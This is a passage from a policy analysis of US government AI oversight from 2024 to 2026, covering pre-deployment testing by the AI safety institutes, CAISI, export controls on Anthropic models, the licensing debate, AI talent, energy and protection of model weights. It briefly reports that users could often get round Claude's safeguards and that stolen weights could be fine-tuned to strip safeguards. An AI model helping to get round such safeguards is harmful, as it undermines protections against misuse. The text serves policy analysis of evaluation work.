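Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the clearest case for compulsory testing. It criticizes a later voluntary scheme, but the criticism applies equally to Biden's. A voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". It reaches companies already inclined to cooperate and misses any that are reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or likely to change their minds. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic do not answer this objection, because both companies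 chose to take part.

Other critics worried about the institute's closeness to the companies it tested. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* noted that the institute's successor still described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" and not as an independent evaluator. Winfree had a similar worry. He saw the industry's support for the institute as "classic regulatory capture", in which large companies choose their own regulator and use it against smaller rivals, and he wanted Congress to refuse to authorise the institute. The memorandum made this closeness hard to avoid, since the institute depended on companies for access and so had a reason not to annoy them.

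A compulsory pass mark is only as good as the test behind it. The Just Security article concedes that tests for many harms are still crude or disputed, but makes an exception for cybersecurity. A model either finds and exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, so the government could set a threshold there and make testing compulsory for models that cross it. It is much harder to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. On this view, the government could have begun with compulsory cyber tests and kept the biological ones voluntary until the science improved, but that would have needed an act of Congress.

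## What the government tested, from November 2024 to December 2026

In the eight weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published detailed results from their joint tests of two American frontier models, which they had carried out before the developers released them. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December.

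### The joint evaluations

Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access, and the company received the findings before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The Claude evaluation also covered the model's safeguards against misuse.

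Some tests were questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, with a task and some software tools inside an isolated virtual computer. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it and returned the output, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts also watched the models at work to judge their strengths and weaknesses.

The testers compared each model with others already on the market, because a dangerous ability matters more if no available model has it. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. The table shows each model's main scores beside the score of the best comparison model on the same test.

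| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

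The American hacking test used 40 challenges from public competitions in which contestants exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Claude solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model solved.

The British testers used 47 challenges, including 32 they had commissioned or written privately, partly to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. On apprentice-level challenges, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's score as 46% in one summary but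 36% in their detailed results, the figure NIST also published.

In biology, only the American institute published results. It used multiple-choice questions about practical research that PhD-level scientists had also answered. With software tools, Claude did slightly better than the scientists at interpreting DNA and protein sequences and about as well at reading tables. It did much worse at planning the assembly of DNA molecules, correcting laboratory protocols and reading figures. o1 matched the scientists only at reading tables and, when the testers took its most common answer over 20 tries, at DNA assembly. On some sequence questions, o1 generally did worse without a list of possible answers, so it had probably got some of its marks by eliminating wrong options.

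In the American test of AI development, a score of 0% meant the AI had not improved a machine-learning model, and 100% meant it had matched the best human improvement. Claude scored higher than the comparison models, while o1 scored about the same as them. Both institutes found that users could often get round the safeguards that they tested on Claude, as earlier research had found with other systems.

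These scores are rough, and a ten-point gap between two models shows little by itself. US AISI and UK AISI gave a standard error of about eight points for o1's 45% on the American hacking test, almost as large as o1's ten-point lead. Claude's scores also changed between the two evaluations. It solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level challenges in the first and 46% of 13 in the second, where it served as a comparison for o1. On the AI development test, Claude scored 57% in the first evaluation, but no comparison model, including Claude, scored above 49% in the second. The testers may have changed the tasks or the scoring.

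The tests also fell well short of measuring the dangers that most concerned the memorandum's drafters. The British scale of hacking skill went up to the level of a well-resourced state, but only two challenges required expert skill, and none required more. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the biology questions they gave Claude covered ordinary research, not knowledge of biological weapons. After testing o1, the American institute remained uncertain how its results related to real-world risk. Biden had ordered classified tests partly to fill such gaps. In both technical reports, the institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

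### One published result towards a target of two

The memorandum gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute published the results of its Claude evaluation within that time, but the evaluation cannot count towards the target because Anthropic had released the model two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

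The o1 evaluation can count because OpenAI released the model 42 days after the signing. The evaluation covered hacking, biology and the automation of AI development. The published results include no test of help with chemical weapons, which was also on Biden's list, and they cover malicious autonomy only through the hacking tasks.

The institute published no similar report on another American model by the deadline, so the published results document testing of only one model out of two. The institute probably tested more, since it had agreements with two companies that were releasing models frequently, and its successor later announced a much larger total.

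### The other testing tasks

The clearest response to the memorandum was a new taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute announced on 20 November 2024 and chaired. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health.

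The taskforce's member agencies agreed to develop tests together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, on subjects ranging from nuclear, biological and chemical security to conventional military capabilities. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, describes this as putting into practice the approach the memorandum had directed. The taskforce gave the institute a regular way to work with these agencies. It outlasted the Biden administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

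For the o1 evaluation, for example, specialists from the NSA and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, read transcripts of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The institute's guidance for developers is harder to credit to the memorandum, because NIST had published a first draft on managing the misuse of dual-use models on 26 July 2024, three months before Biden signed. There is no public record that the institute issued a final version by the April 2025 deadline. In July 2026, after Trump had rescinded the memorandum, NIST announced a service related to the benchmarks Biden had requested. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the service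 would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data private should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

The public record of the classified work is mostly blank. PNNL (2024), an Energy Department laboratory in Washington State, announced that it had joined TRAINS, but that shows only that the department was taking part. There is no public record of whether:

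- the NSA had its classified hacking tests ready by February 2025;
- the Energy Department completed its first 30-day nuclear evaluation of a frontier model by April 2025;
- the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute wrote their plan for classified biological and chemical tests, or the Energy Department began the pilot project that was to follow;
- the president received the first yearly reports on testing, due in July 2025.

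Much of the agencies' work was secret, so none of this shows that they failed to do it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the most sensitive part of the testing system ever worked as intended.

### A new name and more partners

In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and make sure that commercial AI met national security standards.

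The work changed less than the statement suggested. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, the same role the institute had under the memorandum. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had been expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, yet continued to evaluate models. One published evaluation covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek underperformed in areas including accuracy, security and cost. The finding suited the administration, which wanted the world to use American AI.

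On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's July 2025 plan for AI. CAISI could now test models from five major American developers before and after release.

The agreements also dealt with some of the practical problems that Biden had left to officials. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that they support testing in classified environments, which would let specialists use secret information. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies could take part and comment through TRAINS.

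CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is the best evidence that testing continued and grew under Trump. But CAISI did not break the figure down by date, subject or company, or say how many of the tests took place before release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

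CAISI may then have published even less. On 26 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd argued that the ability to evaluate frontier AI, in government and in industry, would "only become more critical". His letter does not establish who gave the order or why (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

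### Access before release

By the time of Budd's letter, Trump had chosen the NSA to lead one kind of testing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. That skill can help a defender repair a system or an attacker break into it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) names Mythos as one reason the administration moved away from its hands-off approach.

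Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, three days before he rescinded the memorandum. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models could hack and to set a threshold above which a model would be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified.

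The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The public release might come later. Earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

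This system was narrower than Biden's. The threshold depended only on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role. CAISI kept its agreements with developers, though, and NSPM-11 included separate provisions for the government's own testing.

The new order had the same basic weakness as the memorandum, because companies could refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the government might define covered models too narrowly, or that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. If companies did cooperate, federal systems would hold sensitive details of their models, giving hackers a new target. The order provided no new money and left unclear what resources agencies would have for the technical work.

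### June 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI

Within ten days of the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. According to Cai and Haslett's Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), the administration asked Amazon for feedback, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns that users could get round the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

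On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Foreign Policy In Focus, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

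The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered models with similar abilities.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

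### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several commentators concluded that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the supposedly voluntary order had created a mandatory approval system, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI proved it. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives OpenAI's case particular weight because, until then, it had been unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic or starting an industry-wide policy.

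Adam Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the export controls made every later request look like a threat. In his view, OpenAI's agreement to a limited launch was not really voluntary, because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. When officials then cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, he says, they were in effect approving a product.

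Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He objects that Trump could do so without published standards or clear limits. Hypothetically, an administration could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. To guard against such abuses, Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies challenge restrictions in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn them.

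The order creates no legal licensing requirement for AI models, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not have created such a scheme without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had taken a similar view of the law a month before the order. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they proposed voluntary testing through CAISI and CISA instead.

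But section 3(c) limits only how officials may read that section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic through export controls. A company could therefore decline to join the framework and still lose its product, which supports Conner's point about pressure. His claim that a lasting system exists is less certain because it rests on two cases in one month. The government intervened in Anthropic's case after release, which resembles a product recall more than a licence.

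Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including the advanced ones from China. One policy adviser it quoted said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those. American companies therefore bear most of the delay. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

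The available evidence does not include the framework itself. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had settled the details of the hacking tests, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for joint testing, such as the American and British institutes did in 2024. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing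 to release information about the framework.

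## Building up the American AI industry: talent, computing power and energy

Section 3.1 of the memorandum makes the health of the American AI industry a matter of national security. The government cannot easily replace the private companies that build frontier models. These companies led their foreign rivals, but according to the memorandum, those rivals "may soon devote resources to research and development" that American developers could not match without government support. Biden therefore told agencies to strengthen what the industry relied on, especially skilled people and computing power.

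### The case for government help

On the day Biden signed the memorandum, Jake Sullivan explained it in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that AI differed from earlier technologies in how fast it was developing, how uncertain its future was, and how far private companies were ahead of the government. He said American companies had given the country "a real national security lead", but that the lead was "not guaranteed". He also noted that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training the companies' models.

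Some of the experts Sullivan had consulted expected AI progress to speed up within the decade, and others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would. He wanted the government to be ready for either. That is difficult with infrastructure, because power lines take years to build and somebody has to commit to them before knowing which forecast is right.

Sullivan warned that the United States would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" to the grid within a few years. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. CSIS compared his estimate with the country's total generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts, of which 20 gigawatts would be less than 2% and 300 gigawatts would be 24%. CSIS noted that the country had not expanded its infrastructure that much, that quickly, in many decades.

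CSIS also suggested that AI might account for as much as 25% of American electricity consumption in the higher case. This is only a rough guide, because capacity, the most that power stations can produce at one moment, is different from consumption. Wind and solar farms produce far less than their capacity over a year, while data centres run day and night.

Other forecasts were closer to the bottom of Sullivan's range. The Energy Department expected data centres of all kinds to use between 7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from about 4.4% in 2023. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, or 4% of the capacity CSIS cited. That figure was well short of "hundreds", even though Anthropic stood to gain from the faster permits and grid connections it was proposing.

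Biden's national economic adviser, Lael Brainard, argued in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) that American companies had developed important technologies before, only for production to move abroad for lack of public support. Janet Egan of CNAS thought this was already starting to happen with data centres. Delays in getting permits and power at home had encouraged investment in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where energy was cheap and regulation light. If that continued, companies might train more of their advanced models outside the United States.

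Her colleague Paul Scharre wrote that the American lead "doesn't amount to much" if the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

### What the president could order

A president can restrict chip exports largely on his own authority. Promoting an industry is harder, as Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out, because research spending and immigration reform usually need Congress to act.

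| Aim | What Biden told agencies to do | What was outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Attract skilled foreigners | Use existing legal powers; look for ways to process visas faster | Congress sets the number of green cards |
| Understand the industry's strengths | Study the talent market and the industry's competitive position | Little, until the studies recommended new laws or spending |
| Build data centres and power lines | Coordinate federal permits and incentives | States and localities control most land use; Congress writes environmental law |
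| Give researchers computing power | Share resources through an existing pilot project | Congress decides the budget |
| Invest in AI technologies | Use existing investment powers; assess the need for new ones | Congress provides the money and any new powers |

### Skilled workers

Biden declared it a national security priority to help foreigners with AI skills lawfully enter and work in the United States. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments were to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in quickly, after appropriate vetting. The national security adviser had 90 days to call a meeting on faster visas for applicants working with sensitive technologies. The agencies were to consider narrowing the criteria that trigger a request for a security opinion from Washington and providing more resources for processing.

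The memorandum made attracting foreign AI specialists a national security priority, which the 2023 order had not done, though it also included measures to attract them. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS thought this was a bold step during an election campaign. She expected opposition from both parties, because section 3.1 mentions developing talent at home but orders nothing specific to achieve it. She also noted that Biden had left "appropriate vetting" undefined. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether an applicant's links to a rival country should count, and whether students should face the same checks as company employees.

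The study of the talent market was due on 22 April 2025, but the Council of Economic Advisers published it as the *AI Talent Report* (2025) on 14 January, six days before Biden left office. The report does not mention the memorandum, though it covers what Biden had asked for.

The economists found that the industry depended heavily on foreigners. In 2022, 59% of the AI-related doctorates from American universities went to people who were not US citizens, although the report's summary says "nearly half". Job advertisements asking for AI software skills grew by about 32% a year between 2015 and 2022, while the number of relevant doctorates grew by only 3% a year. China awarded almost twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States in 2022, but American universities still trained more of the researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

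The report also supported Biden's view that immigration rules were an obstacle. Among foreigners with AI doctorates in the United States, 60% reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of their counterparts in other countries. More than half of those who had left cited immigration as a factor. But the economists estimated that about as many AI graduates moved to the United States after their doctorates as left, so the country was missing a chance to gain talent more than suffering a net loss. They recommended targeted immigration reform.

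Trump moved in the opposite direction on 19 September 2025, when he signed a proclamation on the H-1B visa, the main temporary visa for skilled professionals. It required employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for a worker outside the country. The requirement was to last a year initially, with exceptions in the national interest. He too appealed to national security, arguing that abuse of the programme discouraged Americans from careers in science and technology. The memorandum was still in force, so for more than eight months the government's formal policy was to ease the entry of AI experts while employers had to pay the new fee to hire many of them.

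NSPM-11 ended that contradiction in June 2026 by dropping the immigration goal. In the White House text, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. He also gave the government's personnel office 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts to call on when needed. These measures may strengthen the government's workforce, but they do not increase the number of people AI companies can hire.

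### Data centres and electricity

Biden's officials had begun work on faster permits before he signed the memorandum. After they met with the industry in September 2024, the White House (2024) announced a task force on AI data centres, led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office. As part of this effort, the Army Corps of Engineers identified existing general permits that could speed up construction, and the Energy Department advised developers on reusing the sites of closed coal plants.

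The memorandum also called for an economic assessment of the industry's advantages and the risks to them. Biden suggested five subjects: chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and its electricity needs, and organisations large enough to develop frontier models. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), also published on 14 January, was more than three months early but covered only electricity and permits. It left out most of the suggested subjects, though the talent report dealt with skilled workers.

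According to the assessment, a new transmission line took about four years to build on average. An environmental impact statement, the most detailed kind of federal review, also took about four years, and a federal wetlands permit took up to two. Companies could generally pursue these at the same time, but state and local permits could add years. For energy projects completed in 2023, the median wait between asking to join the grid and starting commercial operation was five years. The federal government could shorten its own reviews, but a data centre might still have no power when construction finished.

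Biden tried to get round some of these obstacles by offering federal land. The same day, he signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites to companies for data centres needing a gigawatt or more, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The companies had to power the data centres with clean energy. According to the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), one reason for the plan was that building AI at home would help keep powerful future systems out of adversaries' hands.

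Trump kept this order for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025. He objected to what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) called its "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". His replacement order, the White House's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offered help to data centres that would add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and to related power and chip projects. It directed the Commerce Department to launch a programme of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

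Trump published his AI Action Plan the same day. Its premise is much the same as section 3.1's. In an extract published by CNAS, the plan predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

Biden and Trump also agreed on some of the methods. Biden's assessment had recommended wider use of categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of projects a detailed environmental review, and Trump's plan recommended them for data centres. Trump's main reversal was over the source of the power. Biden wanted clean energy and had tied the permitting work to his climate goals, whereas Trump promised in his plan to "reject radical climate dogma", the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Trump also wanted to stop existing power stations from closing too early and to draw on backup generators when demand was high.

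By the time Trump rescinded the memorandum, his policy on commercial data centres was based on his own order and plan. NSPM-11 deals only with the computing power that national security agencies need. It gave officials 90 days to write a plan for this, including highly secure facilities and a range for testing AI.

### Computing for researchers, and public money

In Section 3.1, Biden also told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to keep using the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot to distribute computing power and data to those who could not afford to train large models. Recipients were to include universities, non-profits and independent researchers, among them trusted collaborators abroad.

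The pilot did not depend on the memorandum. It originated in a 2020 law that required the foundation to set up a task force on the idea, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). In January 2026, a year into Trump's term, the committee still described the pilot's purpose as expanding access to data and computing power. Congress and the foundation did more to sustain the pilot than Biden's instruction, which had only called for it to continue.

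The memorandum also directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computing facilities. It gave the Energy Department 180 days to start testing whether developers could train and run frontier-scale models using computers and data spread across several sites.

The instruction on investment was much vaguer. Biden told five parts of the government, including the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, to use their existing powers to support important AI technologies at home and abroad, but he named no amount or project. Sullivan complained in his speech that federal spending on non-defence research had fallen significantly that year, and that Congress had not funded the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, its 2022 law to support chip manufacturing and research.

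The manufacturing part of the same law shows how much more Congress could do, since nothing in section 3.1 was on a comparable scale. According to Biden's assessment, it put the United States on course to make nearly 30% of the world's most advanced chips by 2032, up from none when he took office, though this was the administration's own forecast.

There is also little reason to credit either president's AI orders with the industry's continued strength. In January 2026, Trump's economists argued in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that he was laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) reported that they found the country was sustaining its lead. But companies were investing heavily before either president issued an infrastructure order.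 Private spending on building data centres had already doubled, after inflation, in the two years before Biden's assessment.

### The companies as a national asset

Treating a few companies as a national asset ties the government's interests to theirs. Officials who believe national security depends on these companies have a reason to protect them from competitors, regulation, and safety findings that might delay a product. The companies can present requests for cheaper power or faster permits as matters of security. Their interests still differ from the government's. Chilukuri pointed out that frontier developers largely govern themselves and sell mostly to other companies and to foreign governments.

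Sullivan acknowledged a "healthy tension" between supporting American technology companies and ensuring fair competition, safety and respect for people's rights, but said the government was "fully capable" of managing it. Biden's defenders can also point out that the memorandum makes competition a goal alongside innovation and supports researchers without large budgets.

The assessment that followed attributed part of the American advantage to the country's refusal to rely on "national champions", companies that a government favours over their domestic rivals. It warned that dominant companies could shut out competitors by controlling data or computing power, and advised agencies not to give such companies special waivers. *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (Biden, 2025) also promised some of the new computing capacity to small businesses and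 startups.

These protections were weak, however. Section 3.1 gave no orders to the agencies that enforce competition law, and the promise to startups was part of the infrastructure policy that Trump revoked six months later. The NAIRR pilot lasted longer, but it was meant to support research and could hardly create a rival to the leading companies. Google had spent $191 million on computing power alone to train one recent model, by the assessment's figures, and such costs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016.

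The government's dependence on these companies did not stop it from forcing Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026.

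## Intelligence priorities and the protection of American AI from theft

Section 3.2 of the memorandum is about protecting the AI industry that Biden wanted to build up. It says foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own national security goals. Such states had already used research collaborations, investments, insiders and hacking to collect other American science. CSIS explained that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models would make little sense if China could steal them in a cheap espionage campaign.

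Biden's first order in this section was to review the government's intelligence priorities, which guide what American spies and analysts work on.

### How the government ranks intelligence subjects

The president uses a list called the President's Intelligence Priorities to tell the intelligence agencies which subjects matter most. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) requires the National Security Council's Deputies Committee to meet at least every two years to update the list and recommend it to the president. If the deputies disagree, the question goes to the heads of their departments, and then to the president if the department heads also disagree.

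The Director of National Intelligence turns this list into a more detailed ranking of topics, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which is unrelated to the framework on government uses of AI. A January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, sets the rules for the ranking. A senior government expert leads the work on each topic. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier, but only the director can change a ranking. Under Biden's 2022 procedure, the director can also raise a topic to "Priority 1" for up to 180 days in a crisis, after consulting the adviser.

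The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls this ranking perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. Agencies label their requests for information and their plans for analysis with its codes, and they must consider it in their budgets and staffing. The director reports to the president every year on how well the agencies have responded.

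If foreign hacking of AI laboratories moved up the ranking, the CIA might ask its sources which foreign agencies wanted a company's model weights, and the NSA might look for signs that hackers were preparing to break into the company's network. That work would have a stronger claim to any satellite or team of linguists that another subject also needed. But a higher ranking brings no new money by itself, so unless Congress provides more, the extra people have to come from other work.

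### The orders in section 3.2

The National Security Council staff and the director's office had 90 days to review both sets of priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries such as chipmaking.

On the day of the signing, Sullivan said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that the memorandum made threats against the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", which would mean more resources and people. The public text orders only a review. Sullivan may still have been right, because he and Biden chose the top-tier priorities and could have made the decision separately or put it in the classified annex. The rankings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI moved up or what Trump's officials did with the review, which was due on their third day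 in office.

The director's office also had 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Several departments were then to reduce those risks, as far as the law allowed. The memorandum gives no examples of nodes, but an obvious one would be a factory that makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An enemy could disrupt it by stopping its shipments, or compromise it by tampering with chips so that they leaked data or failed later. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* noted that the memorandum and Sullivan's speech concentrated heavily on computing resources.

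Officials would have had good reason to keep the list secret, since a saboteur could also use it. But that means outsiders cannot check whether it exists or whether agencies dealt with the weak points on it.

The last order went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. Biden told it to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets about training techniques, better algorithms, advances in hardware, or critical technical artifacts such as model weights. An investor with a small stake in an AI startup might, for example, get a board seat and learn how the company trains its models without hacking it. The order did not tell the committee to block such deals.

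Biden also warned about "gray-zone methods", such as foreign laws that make companies hand over technology or store data in those countries. CFIUS was poorly placed to stop these methods because it reviews foreign investment in the United States. Section 3.2 orders no other agency to address them.

### Watching foreign AI

All of these orders concern foreign operations against American AI. Biden left the countering of adversaries' own use of AI to the classified annex.

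In section 4(e) of the published text of NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, from chips to finished applications. The instruction also covers how foreigners use and govern AI, where this threatens American security, the economy or competitiveness. The State Department was to write a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and working with them against these threats.

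Under section 3.2, an analyst might ask who was trying to break into an American laboratory. Under section 4(e), the analyst might ask how many advanced chips a Chinese developer had, or what the Chinese army was doing with its models. The wording is not limited to adversaries, so it could arguably cover an ally's AI regulations if officials thought those regulations threatened American competitiveness.

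Trump directly made foreign AI an intelligence priority but set no deadline, whereas Biden had ordered a review. Biden's unpublished annex may have contained a very similar order, in which case the main change was that Trump published his. The public documents therefore do not show that American agencies ignored foreign AI under Biden.

### What a thief gains

The memorandum's category of critical technical artifacts is meant to cover the information that would save a thief the most. Google, for example, spent $191 million on computing power to train one of its models, and a rival that wanted the same abilities could avoid much of that expense by stealing this information.

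If the rival has only a published paper about the model, it knows roughly which methods worked. It still has to write the software, gather the data and pay for its own training run, possibly after several failed attempts.

Stealing the training code would save a rival months of engineering and some of the failures. But the code only specifies how to train a model, so the rival would still need the data and most of the $191 million of computing.

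A rival with the model's weights could skip the training. It would need software and enough computers to run the model, at a small fraction of the cost of training. It could also fine-tune the model to remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer could neither cut off access nor see what the rival was doing with it.

A rival cannot learn how to train a better model from weights alone, however, so weights lose value as newer models appear. A rival that wants to build a successor might gain more from the code, the data and the people who know how to use them. The memorandum's definition accounts for some of this, since it can cover data and code as well as weights, and it notes that future kinds of AI may have different critical artifacts.

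### The theft from Google

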